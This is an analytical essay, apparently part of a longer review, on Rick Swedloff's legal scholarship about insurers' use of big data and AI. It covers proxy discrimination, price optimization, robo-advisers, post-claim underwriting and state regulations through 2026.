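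They also differ on remedies. Helveston would leave insurance for businesses largely alone and regulate what individuals buy, partly through community rating, which requires an insurer to charge everyone in a community the same price. This proposal is more definite than Swedloff's advice that each state should first decide what insurance is for. Community rating could bring back adverse selection, though less so where the law or a mortgage lender requires people to buy cover.

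### From pricing to AI

In his next talks, Swedloff turned from pricing to claims. He presented "Big Data and Policyholder Statements" at an insurance fraud symposium in Southampton on July 13, 2016, and at the University of Connecticut on April 13, 2017. Fraud was one of the three uses of big data that he had listed in 2014 and then set aside. Davey, who worked on insurance fraud at Southampton, may have brought him there, though nothing in the record confirms this. The two were working together by January 2020, the date on their unpublished paper *Insurance Without Cause*.

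Customers can lose their cover if they misstate something to their insurer. Davey and Bek recall an English case from the 1960s in which an underwriter testified that he would have refused to insure a man who stole apples at 17 and then led a blameless life for 50 years, because the man was so much more likely to steal diamonds at 67. Investigating everyone's past used to be too expensive. With big data, an insurer can check far more statements, including ones that have little to do with the loss.

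By 2018 Swedloff was using the term "artificial intelligence" in his titles. He presented "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Insurance Regulation" at an American Law Institute conference in Washington on April 6. The American Law Institute's *The Future of Insurance Law and Regulation* (2018) lists him on a panel about modernizing the regulation of rates and markets, with Birnbaum, Da Lin of Harvard Law School and Dave Snyder of an insurers' trade association.

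Snyder had said earlier that one would expect insurers in a competitive market to treat mileage differently from one another. In his paper for the event, Birnbaum disagreed. He argued that if mileage predicts claims, it should affect prices in much the same way at every company, so large differences suggested that the prices were arbitrary. The argument is strong but not conclusive, since insurers may have different customers and combine mileage with different information.

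Swedloff's curriculum vitae lists one more talk on the subject, "AI as Insurance Deregulator," at the American Risk and Insurance Association's annual meeting in Chicago. He dates it August 5, the day the meeting began. The association's *ARIA 2018 Annual Meeting Program* (2018) lists him as speaking the next morning, in the opening plenary session, on how big data was affecting insurance law.

In the author's note to his 2020 article, Swedloff writes that he presented sections of it in Southampton, Connecticut and at the American Law Institute conference. He does not mention Chicago, so the article's link with the Chicago talk is an inference. The talk's title fits the article's main argument, that AI can undermine consumer protections without anyone repealing them.

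## The 2020 article on regulating insurers that use AI

Swedloff opens *The New Regulatory Imperative for Insurance* (*Boston College Law Review*, June 2020) with a letter that New York's Department of Financial Services sent in January 2019 to life insurers that used algorithms and predictive models. The department told them to keep race, national origin, sexual orientation and several other traits out of their underwriting and pricing, and to explain why some customers paid more than others. It had been investigating reports that life insurers were using unconventional data, according to Sidley's *NYDFS Issues Guidance* (2019).

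Mayer Brown's *An Unconventional Circular Letter* (2019) described the department as the first American regulator to set specific rules for such data in financial services. Swedloff was less impressed, because New York already barred insurers from pricing by race. He read the letter as an instruction to obey existing law and be open about it, and he thought neither the ban nor the duty to explain would work on AI.

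In ordinary statistical pricing, an analyst first chooses variables that might affect losses, such as a house's age, its materials, its distance from a fire station and whether its residents smoke. A regulator can read the list, strike out anything forbidden and ask about the rest. A machine-learning model can instead find correlations in tweets, searches and shopping records, without anyone having chosen the variables for a reason that a regulator could examine.

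Explanations may not help much either. Swedloff gives the hypothetical example that people with more Twitter followers die younger. An insurer could say that they tweet when they should be exercising, and this might be true, but the model did not use that reasoning to set the price. In The Actuary's *Big Data, Big Discussions* (2022), Neil Sprackling, who ran Swiss Re's American life and health business, defended pricing with factors that have no causal link to losses. He said that insurers already use many such factors and that actuarial standards allow it. This is a fair defense of correlation, but it also suggests that New York was asking for explanations that insurers often do not have.

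### How a model can rebuild race

If one racial group has higher claims on average and the state forbids insurers to use race, an insurer's model may first use zip codes, which often track race. If the regulator bans those too, the model may find a less obvious proxy. In the hardest case, only a large set of variables together stands in for race.

A model could infer race from a list of habits that a regulator might not connect with race. For example, if two groups are the same size, and each habit is found in 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other, guessing a person's group from one habit is right 60 percent of the time. If the habits are otherwise unrelated, counting ten of them raises this to about 73 percent, and counting a hundred raises it to about 98 percent. Real habits overlap, so a model would need more of them to be as accurate, but Swedloff expects models to use hundreds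 or thousands of data points.

The model keeps the combination only because it helps to predict claims, not because of race as such. Three months earlier, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) had stated this condition more precisely in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. They define proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that burdens a protected group and is useful at least partly because it burdens that group.

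In their example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that promotes genetic testing among African Americans. The tests look for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, so the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetics. It is probably not discriminating by proxy on race, even if African Americans pay more, because membership would predict claims just as well among people of the same race.

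Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination by AI "virtually inevitable" only when a forbidden trait predicts losses in a way that permitted data cannot capture more directly. If race predicts claims only because it tracks income, and the model already has good data on income, inferring race would barely improve its predictions. Swedloff considers a wider set of cases, because a vulnerable group can pay more regardless of why a variable predicts losses.

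The remedies differ as well. Prince and Schwarcz consider traditional disparate impact liability and bans on obvious proxies ineffective. One of their alternatives is to let companies use only legally approved factors. American health insurance already works much like this, because the Affordable Care Act lists the factors insurers may use, such as age, tobacco use and location. Sex is not on the list, so insurers cannot use it. An approved list is easier to enforce than a ban on proxies, but insurers lose whatever accuracy the other data would have given them.

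### When a heavier burden matters

Swedloff still wanted regulators to focus on disparate impact, but he did not think every disparate impact was wrong. In his view, that depended on the line of insurance, how convincing the causal explanation was, and what the coverage did for society.

Older people pay more for life insurance, and Swedloff finds this defensible even if a model produces the higher prices without using age. Older people are more likely to die in the coming year, so the causal link between age and risk is strong. They have also had longer to save, and losing their earnings may do less damage to the household.

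Homeowners insurance is a harder case. An insurer that charges more in high-crime areas can also give a causal reason, since burglaries lead to claims. Its prices keep people in safer areas from subsidizing those in riskier ones and might encourage community policing. But if crime rates correlate with race, minority homeowners pay more for coverage that their mortgage lenders require. The crime may have historical causes, and the owners may not be able to afford to move.

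Even a very strong causal explanation may not be enough to justify charging a group higher premiums. Swedloff writes that without the Affordable Care Act, health premiums for women in their twenties and thirties might spike because pregnancy and childbirth are expensive. He thinks it unreasonable to charge the whole cost to women, since men are also involved and society values children.

He does not say how to rank these considerations when they conflict. In 2014 he had said that if a state chose to protect a group, it should forbid insurers to place any extra burden on that group. By 2020 he wanted regulators to weigh each burden separately. The later approach is more workable, but insurers would find it harder to know in advance which prices were lawful.

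Swedloff proposes that, as a first step, regulators let insurers collect data on prices and race, and publish it so that researchers can see who pays more. He admits that the data would not show whether the higher prices were justified.

Lemonade, an online insurer that Swedloff mentions for its sales bot, argues on its website that more precise pricing makes insurance fairer. An insurer with little data has to use crude groups, so careful men pay for reckless ones. With enough data, each customer becomes a "group of one." Lemonade's writer, who is Jewish, burns about two hundred candles over Hanukkah and accepts that this could raise the risk of fire. He argues that it would be wrong to charge him more for being Jewish but fair to charge him for the candles, even if Jews paid more on average as a result.

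Lemonade proposes to check for unfairness by comparing loss ratios across groups. A loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. If Jewish customers pay $1,000 on average and receive $700, while others pay $800 and receive $560, both ratios are 70 percent and the prices pass the test. A lower ratio for one group would suggest that its members pay too much or that the insurer underpays their claims.

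This test is useful, but it can miss the practice Lemonade condemns. An insurer could charge every Jewish customer the average price for Jews, including those who never light candles, and the group's ratio would still be 70 percent. Using the test also means assuming that each group should pay for its own risk, which is the point in dispute in Swedloff's homeowners example. Lemonade does agree with him about data, since it says the best way for such a system to remove bias is to have data on customers' race, sex and religion.

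### Charging loyal customers more

Insurers can also use AI for price discrimination, charging customers of equal risk different prices according to what each will pay. Swedloff compares two drivers who have been with the same company for ten years and are equally likely to crash. Driver A has never complained about the price, but Driver B shops around and has threatened to leave, so the insurer may charge B less. National Public Radio reported differences of as much as 30 percent. With a 30 percent difference, A would pay $1,300 if B paid $1,000.

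Swedloff says that about a third of car insurers were pricing this way in some form, citing a 2014 industry survey. That figure may be too high, since the news report he quotes says that a third combined customer behavior with their loss models but that most had not yet moved on to price optimization, the industry's name for price discrimination. Regulators were still worried, and by May 2016, 18 states and Washington, D.C. had issued notices limiting or banning the practice.

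Robert Hartwig of the Insurance Information Institute, a trade association, defended it to state legislators in 2015. He said insurers had always had some freedom to adjust prices for marketing. They undercharge teenage drivers, for example, to keep the parents as customers. He also argued that competition protects buyers, because anyone who pays too much can switch insurers.

Consumer advocates reply that the practice breaks existing law. Most states forbid rates that are excessive or unfairly discriminatory. Discrimination here means charging some customers more than their risk warrants and others less, whatever their race or sex. If some customers pay less than the cost of their risk, others have to make up the difference.

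Swedloff finds both positions puzzling. In a competitive market, A should leave and the price difference should disappear. Yet hotels and airlines charge people different prices for the same thing, and regulators mostly let them. He suggests insurance is different because drivers and homeowners can hardly do without it, and because accident victims and mortgage lenders rely on it too. Customers also tend to stay with their insurer. In one survey, only nine percent of homeowners had switched in the previous three years.

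That figure does not show that the other 91 percent were overpaying, and some may have liked their insurer. Swedloff writes that if customers value staying, charging them for it is not inefficient, but it still moves a lot of money from customers to insurers. He thinks regulators should not ignore the practice and that there may be a case for banning it, but he does not recommend a ban.

Data from tracking devices could make switching insurers even harder. A careful driver whose insurer has years of her braking records may want to show them to a competitor. If the insurer owns the records, the competitor cannot tell her from a bad driver who is withholding a poor record. Swedloff leaves regulators to decide whether she could take the data with her and whether a bad driver could stop an insurer from passing it on.

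He also returns to the privacy concerns of his 2014 article, but he now calls the story about Target and its pregnant customers apocryphal.

### Tailored policies and automated advice

Swedloff uses the British startup Sherpa as an example of insurance tailored to one person. Sherpa promised cover that would switch on when a customer started driving or left for a vacation. This could save money, but it could also weaken the rules on what a policy must contain. Some states, for example, require insurers to pay a wife whose husband burns down their jointly owned house. A tailored policy might omit this protection. Courts would have no experience with its wording, and customers would struggle to compare it with other policies.

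Sherpa is weak evidence that this was about to happen, because it sold other companies' policies for a monthly fee and could not yet turn cover on and off automatically. Swedloff acknowledges these limits and treats the company as an early warning. He wants regulators to be able to assess the policies on offer and the algorithms that match people to them.

Robo-advisers, programs that recommend insurance, were already in use. Lemonade advertised that its bot Maya would "craft the perfect insurance for you." A human agent needs a license and must keep up with changes in the field, but in 2020 Swedloff found no equivalent requirements for software. Lawsuits also offer customers little protection. In most states an agent has no general duty to work out what coverage a customer needs, even if the customer asks for "full coverage," and companies can design their programs to avoid creating such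 a duty.

Swedloff does not assume that human advice is better than automated advice, because agents often earn commissions that give them a reason to recommend the wrong policy. A well-designed program could avoid this. He would have regulators test programs for accuracy and bias, check that the sequence of questions leads people to suitable cover, and require regular updates. Independent services would have to disclose who pays them. He leaves open whether courts should treat bad automated advice as negligence or as a defective product.

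### Mistakes on the form and low offers

AI could also make post-claim underwriting more common. In this practice, an insurer checks an application for misstatements only after a claim, to cancel the policy and avoid paying. Swedloff imagines a man who applies for homeowners insurance as Bud, the name his friends use, when his legal name is Bernard. The insurer's model has found that people named Bernard have more losses. Nobody could have guessed that the name mattered, but the insurer may now have grounds to cancel the policy.

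For an honest mistake, the insurer generally has to show that a reasonable insurer would have used the correct information and that it would itself have offered substantially different terms. An extra $100 on a $2,000 premium would not be enough. If the difference is larger, the insurer can use its own model to show what it would have charged. Once most insurers price with AI, a court may also accept that a reasonable insurer would rely on whatever the model finds.

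Courts once let insurers refuse to pay a claim over any false statement on an application, even a trivial one. Courts and legislatures later dropped most of that rule. Swedloff fears AI could bring it back, since any answer might turn out to affect the price. He says courts must adjust their standards but does not propose new ones.

They could ask whether a reasonable applicant would have known that the answer mattered. That test would protect Bud but perhaps not the owner in Swedloff's other example, who fails to mention a pit bull. The owner would expect an insurer to care about bites. But the insurer's model links owning a pit bull to neglecting property, and the insurer uses the omission to refuse a claim from someone who slipped on the path.

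In claims handling, AI can help insurers find fraud and pay honest customers sooner. But cheaper investigations may lead insurers to investigate more people, and insurers earn investment income while they delay payment. The software may also learn to underpay. If a customer accepts $4,800 for a $5,000 loss, it might offer the next customer $4,600 and keep lowering its offers until people complain, sue or leave. Many will not, because they do not know what their claim is worth or cannot afford to fight.

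This is a prediction, and Swedloff gives no example of an insurer whose software had done it. It would be hard to detect, because regulators often rely on complaints to find bad claims practices, and the software would be learning to avoid complaints. He proposes publishing the data on payments and delays that most states already collect but largely keep secret, so that researchers could compare companies. They would still need an independent estimate of the losses, because a low payment may only mean that the damage was small.

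### State rules since 2020

Regulators have since begun to look more closely at how insurers' models work. There is no evidence that Swedloff's article influenced them, and state commissioners already had a working group on big data by 2017. In 2021 Colorado became the first state to require insurers to test their algorithms for bias, according to The Actuary, where Sprackling says the industry lobbied against a provision that would have banned correlated factors. A related regulation requires insurers to have a system for managing the risk of unfair discrimination. It first covered only life insurance, but the state extended it to private car insurance and health plans from October 15, 2025, according to the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Notice of Adoption*. Companies in the two new lines have had to show compliance on request since July 1, 2026, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado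 Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025). The notice does not mention homeowners insurance, which Swedloff used as his hard case.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it, according to NAIC (2026). In the bulletin, the NAIC reminds insurers that existing law applies when they use AI, according to McDermott Will & Emery, so the bulletin is open to much the same criticism as New York's 2019 letter. But regulators may also ask insurers for documents about their AI systems, and they are trying to get better at evaluating those systems. The NAIC planned for 12 states to test an evaluation tool from March to September 2026, according to Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues in *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program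 to 12 States*. This is close to Swedloff's main recommendation, that regulators build the technical capacity to understand what insurers' models do.

New York issued broader guidance in July 2024, covering underwriting and pricing beyond life insurance. Insurers are to analyze their data and AI for unlawful discrimination, show that both are actuarially valid and oversee the overall outcomes, according to Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024). The oversight of outcomes partly answers Swedloff's objection to the 2019 letter. However, New York, Colorado and the NAIC all rely heavily on insurers to examine their own systems and keep records for the regulator, whereas Swedloff wanted outside researchers to have the data too.

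### Two papers in progress

Swedloff cites *Insurance Without Cause*, his paper with James Davey, for the point that a causal story about an AI-generated price is at best a rationalization after the fact. The paper was unpublished at the time and does not seem to have been published since. It is less clear whether *The Myth of Libertarian Insurance* was published, because its absence from his faculty page does not prove that it wasn't. Its title echoes a passage in the 2020 article in which he calls pricing purely by individual risk "a sort of libertarian pricing."
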